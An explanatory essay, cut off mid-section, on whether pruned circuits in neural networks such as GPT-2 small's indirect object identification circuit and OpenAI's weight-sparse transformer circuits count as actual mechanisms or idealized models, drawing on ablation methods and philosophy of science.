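# When a pruned subnetwork explains a neural network and when it is only an idealized model of it

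## What it means to explain a network by pruning it

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Developers design the training process but not the computations themselves, so they end up with a network of millions or billions of numbers and no explanation of how it works. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe much of the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break a network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. They hope that understanding the mechanism will let them predict what a network will do on inputs nobody has tried, or spot signs of dangerous reasoning inside it.

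Pruning is one way to find a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that supposedly carries out a given behavior. Researchers pick one behavior, delete most of the network, and check whether the small remainder still produces the behavior with its weights unchanged. If it does, they often present this pruned subnetwork as the explanation of the behavior.

But pruning changes the network, sometimes drastically, and the mechanism that produces a behavior in the pruned network may not be the one that produced it in the original. This raises the question of what kind of explanation, if any, the pruned network gives of the original.

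### Networks as graphs

A network's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output, so they change with every input. Researchers can read activations and also overwrite them during a computation, which makes pruning experiments possible.

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the design behind nearly all recent language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that passes through every layer at that token's position. Each layer computes something from the total and adds the result back in. Attention heads carry information between positions. A head scores the tokens so far for relevance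 to the current one, then copies over a blend of their contents, weighted by score. The head is said to "attend" to the tokens with high scores. The other main parts, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), consist of neurons and work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into logits, one number for every token that could come next, and a higher logit means that token is more probable.

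Since layers only ever add to the stream, the input to any part is a sum of the outputs of earlier parts. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this as

$$y_i = f_i\left(y_0 + y_1 + \dots + y_{i-1}\right)$$

where $y_0$ is the input text in numerical form and $y_i$ is the output of part $i$. This turns the network into a graph. Each part is a node, and an edge runs from part $j$ to part $i$ because $y_j$ is one of the terms in $i$'s sum. A circuit is then a subgraph, some of the nodes and some of the edges.

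The researcher chooses how finely to divide the network. Many studies treat a whole attention head as one node. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses nodes as small as single neurons, in transformers trained with most of their weights at zero so that the circuits are small. Even when the nodes are whole heads and MLPs, the graphs get big. The graph for CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model, has 3.88 million edges.

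### The indirect object identification task

A recurring example in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named and studied in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They asked how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject.

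The sentences came from 15 templates, filled in with random names, places and objects. The main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

The circuit they proposed has 26 attention heads, which they found by hand, working backwards from the output. Roughly, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, and others use that signal to steer a final group, the "name mover heads", away from the repeated name. The name mover heads then copy the remaining name.

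Two years later, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, described this as the most studied circuit in any language model, and the task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) adopts it partly because a single-token answer is easy to score. Even on a task this small, how well the model performs depends on how its answers are scored. That study reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small, well below 99.3%, presumably because it is easier for the correct name to beat one rival name than every other token in the vocabulary.

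### Searching for a circuit with the weights frozen

Engineers were pruning networks long before anyone did it to explain them, because a smaller network takes less compute to run. After pruning, they usually retrain the remaining weights to make up for the ones they removed. This helps the smaller network work well, but makes it unreliable as an explanation of the original, because it may have learned a new way of doing the task.

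Pruning for explanation therefore requires that no kept weight change, a rule called the frozen-weights condition. Bhaskar and colleagues freeze the original weights and train only the choice of which edges to keep. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, likewise stress that they are looking for circuits, not compression. It is unclear how much this condition guarantees, because Wei and colleagues also got above-chance performance by pruning networks with random weights.

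Searches of this kind share a general form. A mask $m$ is a list of zeros and ones, one entry per part, where 1 means keep and 0 means delete. With the weights $\theta$ fixed, the search looks for

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^n} \; L_{\text{task}}(m;\theta) + \lambda \, |m|$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ measures how badly the masked network does on the task, $|m|$ counts the parts kept, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each part kept. A high $\lambda$ yields a tiny circuit that makes more mistakes.

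Trying every mask is infeasible, since even the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small can be kept or removed in about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations. Researchers usually search with gradient descent, the method used to train networks, but it needs quantities that can change smoothly. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore let each mask entry vary between 0 and 1 during the search and round it at the end. Gao and colleagues keep the entries at exactly 0 or 1 whenever they run the network and use a smooth approximation only to work out which way to adjust them. For each of 20 small Python-coding tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, they then report the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed target loss.

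The formula doesn't specify how to measure poor performance. Gao and colleagues score the masked network against the right answers, while Bhaskar and colleagues score it against the full network's output probabilities, including its mistakes. The difference matters a lot for explanation, because a search that rewards right answers doesn't reward keeping the parts that make the network go wrong. For this reason, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), on a competition in finding circuits, keeps two metrics and recommends the one that measures distance from the full model when the aim is to explain the model's whole algorithm. Wei and colleagues add a term to the objective that pushes the discarded part of the network toward random guessing.

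Some methods don't learn a mask. One tries deleting each edge in turn and leaves out those whose removal does little harm. Others use gradients to estimate each part's importance, a technique called attribution, and keep the highest-scoring parts. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, attribution and mask learning did better than the alternatives. All these methods produce a small subgraph with frozen weights, so they raise much the same question about what the subgraph explains.

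### What takes the place of a deleted part

Deleting a part of a transformer amounts to ablating it, which means replacing its activation with another value. Later parts work on a sum of earlier outputs, so leaving a head's output out of the sum gives the same result as setting it to zero. Zero is only one possible replacement, so the researcher has to choose which value to use.

Zero ablation replaces a part's output with zero, but later parts may depend on the typical value of that output as a constant. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 4.8 and 5.2. Setting it to zero removes the small variation that carries information, but it also subtracts about 5 from a sum that the rest of the network has adapted to. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and suspected this was the cause.

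Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters a great deal. If they had averaged over IOI sentences, the ablated heads would still have conveyed that one of the names occurs twice, as it does in every IOI sentence. They instead averaged over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, which kept the information about grammar but removed the repetition. Gao and colleagues average over all of the training text, so the parts outside a circuit give it much less useful information.

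Interchange ablation, also known as activation patching or resample ablation, replaces the activation of one part of the network with that part's activation from a run on another input. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* illustrates this with two prompts, one about the capital of France and one about the capital of Germany. The experimenter runs the network on the France prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Germany prompt but overwrites one part's activation with the saved one. If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", that part carries information about the country, and the network uses that information to answer.

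To test a circuit, researchers typically turn this around: they run the France prompt and give every part *outside* the circuit its Germany value. In the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, a later part receives

$$z\,y_j + (1-z)\,\tilde{y}_j$$

from part $j$, where $y_j$ is the real output, $\tilde{y}_j$ is the output on the partner prompt and $z$ is the mask entry. At $z=1$ the edge is intact, and at $z=0$ only the stand-in gets through.

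Interchange ablation misses parts of a circuit that carry information the two prompts share. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model must tell whether a variable holds a set or a string, and the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name. Part of the circuit copies that name to the end of the text. Patching between the two prompts leaves the name in place, so the test misses this part. Gao and colleagues found that patching made good scores much easier to get and produced less satisfying circuits.

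Miller and colleagues counted six choices in an ablation experiment, including what replaces a removed part's output, how large the parts are, and whether to replace whole nodes or single edges. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. When Miller and colleagues varied the choices on known circuits, the scores often changed a lot, and they concluded that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit. The claim that a circuit does a task on its own always means that it does the task while the rest of the network is set to particular values.

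### Sufficiency, necessity and the usual score

Ablation can test whether a circuit is sufficient or necessary for a task. The circuit is sufficient if it still does the task when everything outside it is ablated, and necessary if the network fails at the task when only the circuit is ablated.

A circuit can pass the sufficiency test but fail the necessity test because networks contain redundant components. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that runs two identical circuits side by side and answers correctly if either one does. Each circuit is sufficient but not necessary, so finding only one misses half the mechanism. Similarly, when they ablated all the name mover heads at once on the IOI task, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. Gao and colleagues ran both tests on their weight-sparse networks and found that ablating the few nodes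 in a circuit severely harmed performance on the task.

The usual score for sufficiency, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use in this form, is

$$\frac{\text{circuit} - \text{fully ablated}}{\text{full model} - \text{fully ablated}}$$

Each term is an average result over the task's inputs. For example, on a task with two possible answers, the full network might have an accuracy of 0.95, the circuit 0.86, and the network with every part ablated 0.50, which is chance. The score is then (0.86 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.36 / 0.45 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the network's accuracy above chance. The necessity test uses the same fraction, except that the first term is the result with the circuit ablated and the rest kept. A good circuit brings this fraction close to 0.

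Papers differ in how they calculate and name these numbers. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit achieves 87% of GPT-2 small's performance, which is a logit difference of 3.10 out of 3.56 with no baseline subtracted. Arora and colleagues call the necessity fraction "completeness", while Wang and colleagues use that word for a harder condition, that the circuit and the full network should behave similarly whichever of the circuit's parts are removed from both. Their circuit failed this condition for some sets of heads.

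An average also doesn't show which inputs the circuit gets right. In the two-answer example, the circuit might fail wherever the full network fails, and on some other inputs too, in which case the two agree on 91% of inputs. Or it might get right all of the 5% that the network gets wrong, in which case they agree on only 81%. The score is 0.8 either way. It can also exceed 1 if the circuit outperforms the full network, as many circuits did in Wei and colleagues' speech models.

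Papers usually call the sufficiency score "faithfulness". Strictly, faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the network actually computes, and a sufficiency score is evidence of that agreement, sometimes weak evidence. Gao and colleagues make the same point about mean ablation, and think full confidence requires some version of a stricter test called causal scrubbing.

### What the circuit is supposed to explain

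A circuit explains a behavior on a task distribution, the set of inputs researchers use to find and test the circuit. For IOI, the behavior is that GPT-2 small gives a higher probability to the name that occurs once than to the name that occurs twice, and the distribution is sentences from 15 templates. This is much narrower than how GPT-2 small keeps track of people. When Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence, "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, against 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. Their knowledge of the circuit had suggested this test, but some heads also behaved in a way that never occurs on the original sentences, which their analysis could not explain.

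Philosophers of science distinguish two ways of simplifying a description, abstraction and idealization. Abstraction leaves out a detail without saying anything false. An astronomer abstracts when she calculates a planet's orbit from its mass, position and speed without mentioning its rocks. Idealization makes a deliberately false assumption so that a system is easier to describe or understand. *Models and Explanation* (Bokulich, 2017) gives the example of evolutionary models that assume infinitely large populations. No population is infinite, but the assumption lets biologists ignore the role of chance in which individuals survive.

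Pruning involves both abstraction and idealization. The claim that 26 heads are responsible for most of GPT-2 small's performance on indirect object identification (IOI) is an abstraction, because it leaves out the other heads. The ablated network used to support the claim is an idealization, because it holds the other heads' outputs at fixed averages whatever names are in the sentence, which is false of GPT-2 small. Much of the dispute is about whether this inaccuracy matters.

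The other distinction is between how-possibly and how-actually explanations. A how-possibly explanation describes a way something could come about, without evidence that it does come about that way, while a how-actually explanation describes how it does come about. Bokulich's example is tiger bush, the striped vegetation of dry regions such as southwest Niger. Several idealized models produce such stripes, but a model explains how the stripes actually form only if the same mechanism is at work in the ground.

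Philosophers disagree about whether how-possibly and how-actually explanations differ in kind or only in how much evidence supports them. Bokulich argues that adding detail doesn't turn the first into the second. If anything, a mechanism is easier to establish as the actual one when it is described more abstractly. For IOI, that would make "the network suppresses the repeated name" a safer claim than any list of 26 heads.

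### Four views of the remainder

On the most straightforward view, a good circuit is the network's actual mechanism, the parts and interactions that produce the behavior, and pruning uncovers it. Others see the circuit as an idealized model. The ablated network misrepresents the original in known ways, but these distortions help show which parts make a difference to the behavior. A more ambitious view treats the circuit as what philosophers call a minimal model, a very simple system that explains a pattern shared by many different networks because their other details don't matter to it. "Minimal" in this sense doesn't refer to the circuit's size. The most skeptical view is that a pruned subnetwork gives only a how-possibly explanation, because it proves that the weights contain one way of doing the task but not that the full network does it that way.

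## The view that a circuit is the network's actual mechanism

Philosophers of science use "mechanism" to mean a set of parts whose organized activities produce some phenomenon, as the valves, chambers and muscle of a heart together pump blood. Mechanists hold that scientists explain such a phenomenon by describing its mechanism correctly. For a neural network, this would mean that GPT-2 small picks "Mary" over "John" because particular attention heads do particular jobs, and that a good circuit identifies those heads and jobs. No matter how well it scored, a circuit that got the right answers in some other way would fail as an explanation.

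### Reproducing a behavior and explaining it

*When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) distinguishes models that explain a behavior from models that merely reproduce it. Ptolemy's system of circles moving on circles predicts where the planets will appear, but nobody now thinks it explains why they move. A slide rule can multiply numbers as well as a person can, but the way it works doesn't explain how the person does it.

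Craver defends the distinction on practical grounds. Someone who knows the mechanism, rather than only the pattern, can say what would happen if conditions changed and the pattern no longer held. He cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. When Povinelli put a trap in the bottom of the tube, three of seven chimpanzees learned to insert the stick at the end farthest from the peanut. He then turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, and they kept following the same rule.

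Craver grades models on two scales. One runs from a sketch full of gaps to a complete description. Gaps are easy to hide behind what he calls filler terms, such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which name a task without describing how it is done. The other scale runs from how-possibly models, through how-plausibly models, to how-actually models, and a detailed model can still be only how-possibly.

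His main example is a 1952 model of the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that nerve cells use to signal. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied a giant nerve fiber in the squid, where the pulse comes from sodium and potassium ions crossing the cell membrane. Their equation for the current includes this term for sodium:

$$G_{\text{Na}}\, m^3 h\,(V - V_{\text{Na}})$$

Here $G_{\text{Na}}$ is the membrane's maximum conductance for sodium, and $V - V_{\text{Na}}$ is how far the voltage is from the point where sodium stops flowing. The variables $m$ and $h$ change with voltage and time, and together set the fraction of the maximum conductance that is available. One can read $m^3h$ as the probability that three "activation" particles have moved into place and that no "inactivation" particle is blocking the way.

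Hodgkin and Huxley had this picture in mind, and their equations fit the data very well. But they wrote that the fit was no evidence for the picture, because equations of a very different form would probably have fit equally well. They used two variables for sodium instead of one because two made the curves easier to fit. Later researchers found the actual mechanism, which is protein channels in the membrane that open and close.

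Craver lists what persuaded neuroscientists that the channels were real. The channels had a stable set of properties, several independent methods detected them, and experimenters could manipulate them to change other things in the cell. They also existed under ordinary conditions, and blocking them changed the action potential. He adds that a mechanism should explain how the phenomenon fails as well as how it normally works. Two proposed mechanisms can give the same predictions for everything a healthy cell does but different predictions for what happens when someone removes the sodium from the surrounding fluid.

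### Why a frozen-weights circuit seems to qualify

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this into a two-part requirement. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components of the mechanism, or to their properties and activities. The dependencies among those variables must correspond to causal relations among the components. A model that meets neither condition only redescribes the phenomenon.

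One of their cases is a model of finger movements. People who move their two index fingers in alternation, faster and faster, eventually start moving them together, and a short equation predicts the switch. But its variables describe the fingers, and nothing in it stands for any part of the nervous system that moves them.

Taken literally, the requirement looks too strict, because it would disqualify any model with even one variable added for convenience. In a version Kaplan published the same year, a model explains to the extent that its variables and dependencies correspond to real ones. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, takes Kaplan and Craver to claim that all explanations in neuroscience appeal to mechanisms. The case for circuits needs only the less general claim that a model explains if it meets the requirement.

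A pruned subnetwork seems well placed to meet the requirement that a model's parts correspond to parts of the real mechanism. Hodgkin and Huxley couldn't see inside the membrane, whereas an interpretability researcher starts with the network's complete wiring diagram. Every node in the subnetwork is a node of the original network, and every edge keeps its trained weight. A separate, simpler model trained to imitate the network's outputs lacks this advantage.

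Experiments are also far easier on neural networks than in biology. A researcher can set any activation in a network to any value and repeat the run exactly, while a physiologist is limited to drugs and electrodes. Under Craver's test, one part acts on another if changing the first changes the second, and interchange ablation carries out this test directly.

Matching the circuit's variables to the network's components therefore takes little further argument, but matching its dependencies to the network's causal relations takes more. Frozen weights fix the function $f_i$ that each part applies to its input, but that input is a sum over earlier parts, and pruning replaces most of the terms with substitute values. Suppose part A sends a signal to part C, and part B normally cancels it, so that A has no effect on C in the full network. Pruning B lets A control C through weights that were there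 all along. The circuit would then contain a dependency that plays no role in the original network's behavior. A mechanist therefore needs evidence, beyond the frozen weights, that the circuit's dependencies also hold when the rest of the network is running.

### Explanations already inside the network

This view assumes there is a fact about how the network does the task, which an explanation can get right or wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defends that assumption, arguing that trained networks contain explanations of their own behavior, which researchers can extract.

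Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument starts from generalization. A network that does well on inputs it has never seen can't be relying on stored answers, so it must have learned regularities in its training data. Regularities allow data to be described more briefly. For example, anyone who knows a pendulum's equation and starting position can reproduce a long record of its swings without storing the record. In the same way, a network that generalizes has internal structure that a short description can capture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of a network's behavior on some set of inputs, given in terms of this learned structure, an "ur-explanation." They grant that the account will sometimes be disappointing, because networks also memorize answers and rely on bundles of faulty rules of thumb.

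An explanation is explanatorily faithful, in their sense, to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. They make this precise in terms of activations. Take a network $M$, a distribution of inputs $D$, and a proposed explanation $E$. The explanation has to be detailed enough to run like a program, so that for any input it yields a predicted activation $s_i$ at each layer $i$, along with a final output. Then run the network on the same input and record its real activations $x_i$. $E$ is explanatorily faithful to $M$ over $D$ to the extent that

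$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{at every layer } i, \text{ for inputs drawn from } D$$

The phrase "at every layer" is important. If $E$ and $M$ agree only in their outputs, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call $E$ behaviorally faithful, and sufficiency scores measure this property. Two programs that sort a list by different methods are behaviorally faithful to each other on every list, but their intermediate steps don't match.

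The definition suggests testing a pruned subnetwork by running it and the full network on the same sentence and comparing their activations part by part. But their activations will differ at every deleted part whose activation varies in the full network, because mean ablation holds that part constant. A circuit can do well only if the comparison is limited to the kept parts or gives the deleted ones little weight. The definition doesn't specify which parts to compare, how to weight them, or how to measure closeness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept elsewhere in the paper that any interpretation holds only at some level of precision and by some measure, and that the right choice depends on the researcher's purpose. Explanatory faithfulness is therefore well defined once someone has made these choices. This is a weaker standard than the term suggests, but a researcher can still use it to discover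 that an explanation with perfect outputs is wrong about the network's internal workings.

A good explanation must be short enough to understand, so a perfect match to the network isn't enough. A complete record of every multiplication in the network would match it exactly but be too long for anyone to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, without offering an argument, that good explanations exist for most of what matters in a network's behavior.

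They then define mechanistic interpretability by four features of the explanations it seeks. The explanations concern the network itself, not the software around it. They are "ontic", meaning they refer to real entities. They trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and evidence could prove them false. "The aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen off the desk" gives a causal chain but isn't ontic, because there is no aether. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but gives no causal chain. A circuit that is the network's actual mechanism has all four features. A circuit that is only a convenient fiction isn't ontic, so by this definition it falls outside mechanistic interpretability, even if it is useful.

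### Explaining a whole system

A further argument for seeking mechanisms is that people cannot otherwise predict how a system will behave in new situations. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, contrast the search for mechanisms with most research on explainable AI, which develops separate methods for separate questions. One popular method, for instance, estimates which features of an input mattered most to a single classification. Kästner and Crook think such methods are useful, but that nobody can learn how the system works as a whole by combining their results. They argue that safety requires this knowledge because nobody can test a system on every input it might receive.

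Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers found that CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. This mistake was explained by the discovery of neurons inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Ordinary reliability testing hadn't revealed the problem, and a method that highlighted the label as the important part of the image wouldn't have explained it.

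Kästner and Crook recommend that researchers study networks as biologists study organisms. Biologists break a capacity into simpler ones, work out which parts are responsible for each, and sometimes try to rebuild the system from what they have learned. Chris Olah and colleagues did all of this with InceptionV1, an image classifier, where they found a circuit for detecting curves that spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters. To test whether its neurons were really detecting particular curved objects, they used artificial curves of varying color and fill, and the neurons responded regardless. One of the researchers then built a curve detector by hand, setting its weights to follow the algorithm they thought they had found, and it responded to images much as the original did.

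Kästner and Crook count the rebuilding as a severe test, meaning that the hypothesis would probably have failed it if it were false. In one respect it is a more severe test than running a pruned subnetwork, because the handmade detector could work only if its maker had understood something, whereas a pruned subnetwork works because training set its weights, whether or not anyone understands them.

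The curve circuit still covers only one of the classifier's capacities. Kästner and Crook want an account of a system's entire functional organization, but a typical pruned circuit covers one behavior on one narrow set of inputs. Mechanists would need a great many circuits, and an account of how they share parts and interact, to make the kind of predictions Kästner and Crook want for high-stakes uses. Kästner and Crook concede that this work requires substantial resources and suggest that it may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high.

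### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

The best evidence so far for the mechanist view comes from the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described in November 2025. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

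The models were trained on Python code, and each of the 20 tasks is a choice between two possible next tokens. One task depends on whether a loop began with `for` or `while`, and another on whether a file's name suggests that the program will read it or write to it. The learned masks had to reach a target loss of 0.15. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right token, so 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% on a typical example.

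The resulting circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those the same method found in a dense model (one with nearly all its weights nonzero) that predicted code about equally well. This comparison supports the mechanist's view in a way that a single small circuit couldn't. If pruning just found some workable subnetwork in any model, it is unclear why the sparse model's circuits would be so much smaller. The simplest explanation is that the sparse model uses a smaller mechanism for these tasks, though it also has fewer edges to begin with, which may account for some of the difference.

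The necessity check supports the same conclusion. Ablating a circuit severely reduced the sparse model's performance, and no other parts took over as they had on the IOI task, which suggests that the model had no backup mechanism. However, a circuit that includes the only channel through which information about a quotation mark reaches the later layers will pass this check even if some of its other parts do nothing important.

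The researchers also relaxed the frozen-weights condition slightly. Pruned models tended to be over- or underconfident, so after pruning they fitted a scale and a shift to the output logits, though they say it is unclear whether this is principled in general. This adjustment can't create a mechanism for matching quotation marks, but it does mean that a circuit's loss depends on the fitted scale and shift as well as the original model's weights.

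The clearest circuit closes strings in Python code. Python accepts both `print("hello")` and `print('hello')`, but the closing quotation mark must match the opening one. In these models' vocabulary, the opening parenthesis and quotation mark form one token, `("` or `('`, and the model must finish with the matching `")` or `')`.

The first step uses two neurons in the first MLP layer. One, which Gao and colleagues call the quote detector, is active on both kinds of opening token and marks that a string has started. The other, the quote type classifier, is positive on `("` and negative on `('`.

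An attention head in a later layer uses the quote type to predict the closing token. For each earlier token, the head computes a key, which helps decide how much attention the token gets, and a value, which is the content to copy. It also computes a query for the current token and multiplies it by each key to get the attention scores. In this head, the key comes from the quote detector, the value comes from the quote type classifier, and the query is roughly a positive constant. The opening token therefore gets a high score at the end of the string, whichever quote type it has, and the head copies that type to the current position. A positive value raises the logit of `")`, and a negative value raises the logit of `')`.

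The entire circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and a reader can follow it by hand. It does well by Craver's standards because the diagram shows which weights make the neuron respond to which tokens, so "quote detector" isn't a filler term. The researchers also checked one of their simplifications outside the task by fixing the query at a constant value over all of the training text. The model's loss rose by less than a fifth as much as when they zeroed the query. They say they are confident that the circuit is how the model closes strings on their task distribution.

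The researchers claim less elsewhere. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text. Another circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. It copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it and later uses the name to look up the type, but its activations are only partly interpretable. The circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing and are disputed in a later replication. These sparse models also aren't the ones people use. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers' attempts to link the two kinds of model through trained "bridges" are preliminary. At best, the string-closing circuit is proof that a pruned subnetwork can be a network's mechanism, which doesn't establish that the 26 heads in GPT-2 small are one.

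### Predicting how the full model fails

Knowing a system's mechanism should also help us predict how it will fail, and the study's most persuasive result is of this kind. In the bracket-counting task, the model has to choose between `]`, which ends a flat Python list, and `]]`, which ends a nested one (a list of lists).

According to the circuit, the model does this by averaging. The token `[` writes a signal into the residual stream. An attention head then gives nearly equal weight to every token so far, which means that its output is the average of the signal over the whole text:

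$$\text{depth signal} \;\propto\; \frac{\text{opening brackets so far}}{\text{tokens so far}}$$

A second head converts this into a yes-or-no answer. If the depth signal is above a threshold, the head raises the logit of `]]`. Otherwise, it outputs almost nothing.

Because the circuit averages over tokens to measure nesting depth, its signal also depends on the length of the list. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, compared with 0.1 for a flat list with one bracket in 10 tokens. But if the nested list runs to 40 tokens, its signal falls to 0.05, below the flat list's. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and mistake a flat list for a nested one when stray opening brackets come before it. Gao and colleagues tested both predictions. Unmatched brackets in a code comment caused the model to close a flat list with `]]`. On long nested lists, the full, unpruned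 model wrongly predicted `]`, in step with the strength of the depth signal in the channel identified from the circuit.

Predictions like these count for more than a good score, and Bayes' rule shows why. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the circuit is the model's mechanism, and $E$ some piece of evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

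Let $E$ be the fact that the circuit reaches the target loss. The search kept adjusting the mask until it found a circuit that did, so a wrong circuit would have reached the target too. The first fraction on the right is therefore close to 1, so the evidence hardly changes the odds. But nobody selected the circuit for predicting mistakes on long lists. If, for example, a wrong circuit had a 10% chance of predicting them and the right one was certain to, correct predictions would turn even odds into ten to one.

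Ayonrinde and Jaburi reach a similar conclusion through the no-miracles argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous. It holds that scientific theories' repeated success at predicting new results would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue similarly that an explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation if it correctly predicts a network's activations layer by layer, including under interventions. The type of prediction matters. The bracket circuit predicted that a pattern would break, and how, whereas Ptolemy's model predicted new planetary positions of the same kind it had been built to fit.

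Gao and colleagues found that long lists also fool dense models of similar ability, which they take as a sign that the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse models. But this also makes the prediction less surprising, and so weaker evidence for the circuit. If models of this size generally lose track of brackets in long lists, for whatever reason, a wrong circuit had a better than 10% chance of yielding the right prediction. The link between the errors and one particular channel is stronger evidence, because a rival account would give no reason to expect it.

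The other reason is that the prediction follows from the averaging, so any set of heads that averaged brackets over the text would make the same mistakes. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that the model averages brackets than that these exact nodes and no others do the averaging.

### How much detail a mechanism needs

Mechanists say that an explanation should describe the relevant parts of a system at the right level. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016), Laura Franklin-Hall argued that even the most developed mechanist accounts fail to separate good explanations from bad ones, because they lack a rule for dividing a system into parts or for choosing how finely to describe it.

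The size of a circuit depends on the researcher's choice of node size, penalty for each part kept, and target loss. Gao and colleagues report that they could make their circuits as accurate as they liked by allowing more edges. If the mechanism has 9 edges at one setting and 90 at another, it is hard to tell which number is a fact about the network.

One good reply from mechanists is that leaving out detail often makes a mechanistic explanation work, as Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013). In their example, a common arrangement in gene regulation, gene A switches on gene B, and gene C switches on only if both A and B are active. Because B takes time to build up, C ignores brief signals from A and responds only to lasting ones. The pattern of connections explains this whatever the three genes are, and adding their chemistry would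 only obscure the explanation. Similarly, the string-closing circuit explains the network's behavior by one signal that marks where to look and another that specifies what to copy, no matter which neurons carry them.

Craver and Kaplan argued in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that mechanists need not want every detail. On their account, a complete explanation includes all and only the factors relevant to the phenomenon, and the phenomenon always involves a contrast between what happened and some alternative. Different details are relevant to different contrasts. Gao and colleagues' tasks have this form. Each pair of strings differs only in the opening quotation mark, so the circuit explains why the model writes `")` rather than `')`. It doesn't explain why the model closes the string at that point instead of adding another word, and a mechanist shouldn't fault it for leaving out the parts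 of the model that do.

This only partly answers the charge that the choice of detail is arbitrary. Relevance in a neural network comes in degrees, and a great many weights slightly affect almost any output, so a rule that admits every relevant factor might include most of the network. Someone has to decide which effects are too small to mention. Kästner and Crook accept that there is no general standard, because different purposes require different amounts of detail. Craver would add that only the cutoff depends on purposes, and that whether a given part affects the outcome is an objective fact.

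The bracket-counting circuit, which Gao and colleagues simplified by hand, is a harder case for the mechanist. In the original model, attention heads in two successive layers write the depth signal into the same channel, and the researchers suspect that the later layer amplifies the earlier one. They deleted the later layer's contribution and scaled up the earlier one to compensate. By Craver and Kaplan's rule, the later layer belongs in the explanation because the strength of the signal determines whether it crosses the threshold. The researchers checked that the two contributions were nearly redundant, and treating them as one is a reasonable way to make the algorithm easier to see. But besides omitting the later layer's contribution, the simplified circuit has the earlier layer supply the whole signal at a strength it never has in the original, so it describes a slightly different model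 from the one they trained.

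## The view that a circuit is an idealized model

A mechanist has to treat the differences between the simplified bracket circuit and the network OpenAI trained as a flaw in the explanation. Many philosophers of science would be less troubled, because scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. On this view, a pruned circuit can describe a network inaccurately and still explain what the network does, as long as the inaccuracies are harmless or helpful, though it is hard to say which ones are.

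### The false assumption

Let $y_j(x)$ be the output of part $j$ when the network runs on input $x$, and let $\bar{y}_j$ be that part's average output over the reference set. Testing a circuit $C$ with mean ablation means running the network as if

$$y_j(x) = \bar{y}_j \quad \text{for every part } j \text{ outside } C \text{ and every input } x$$

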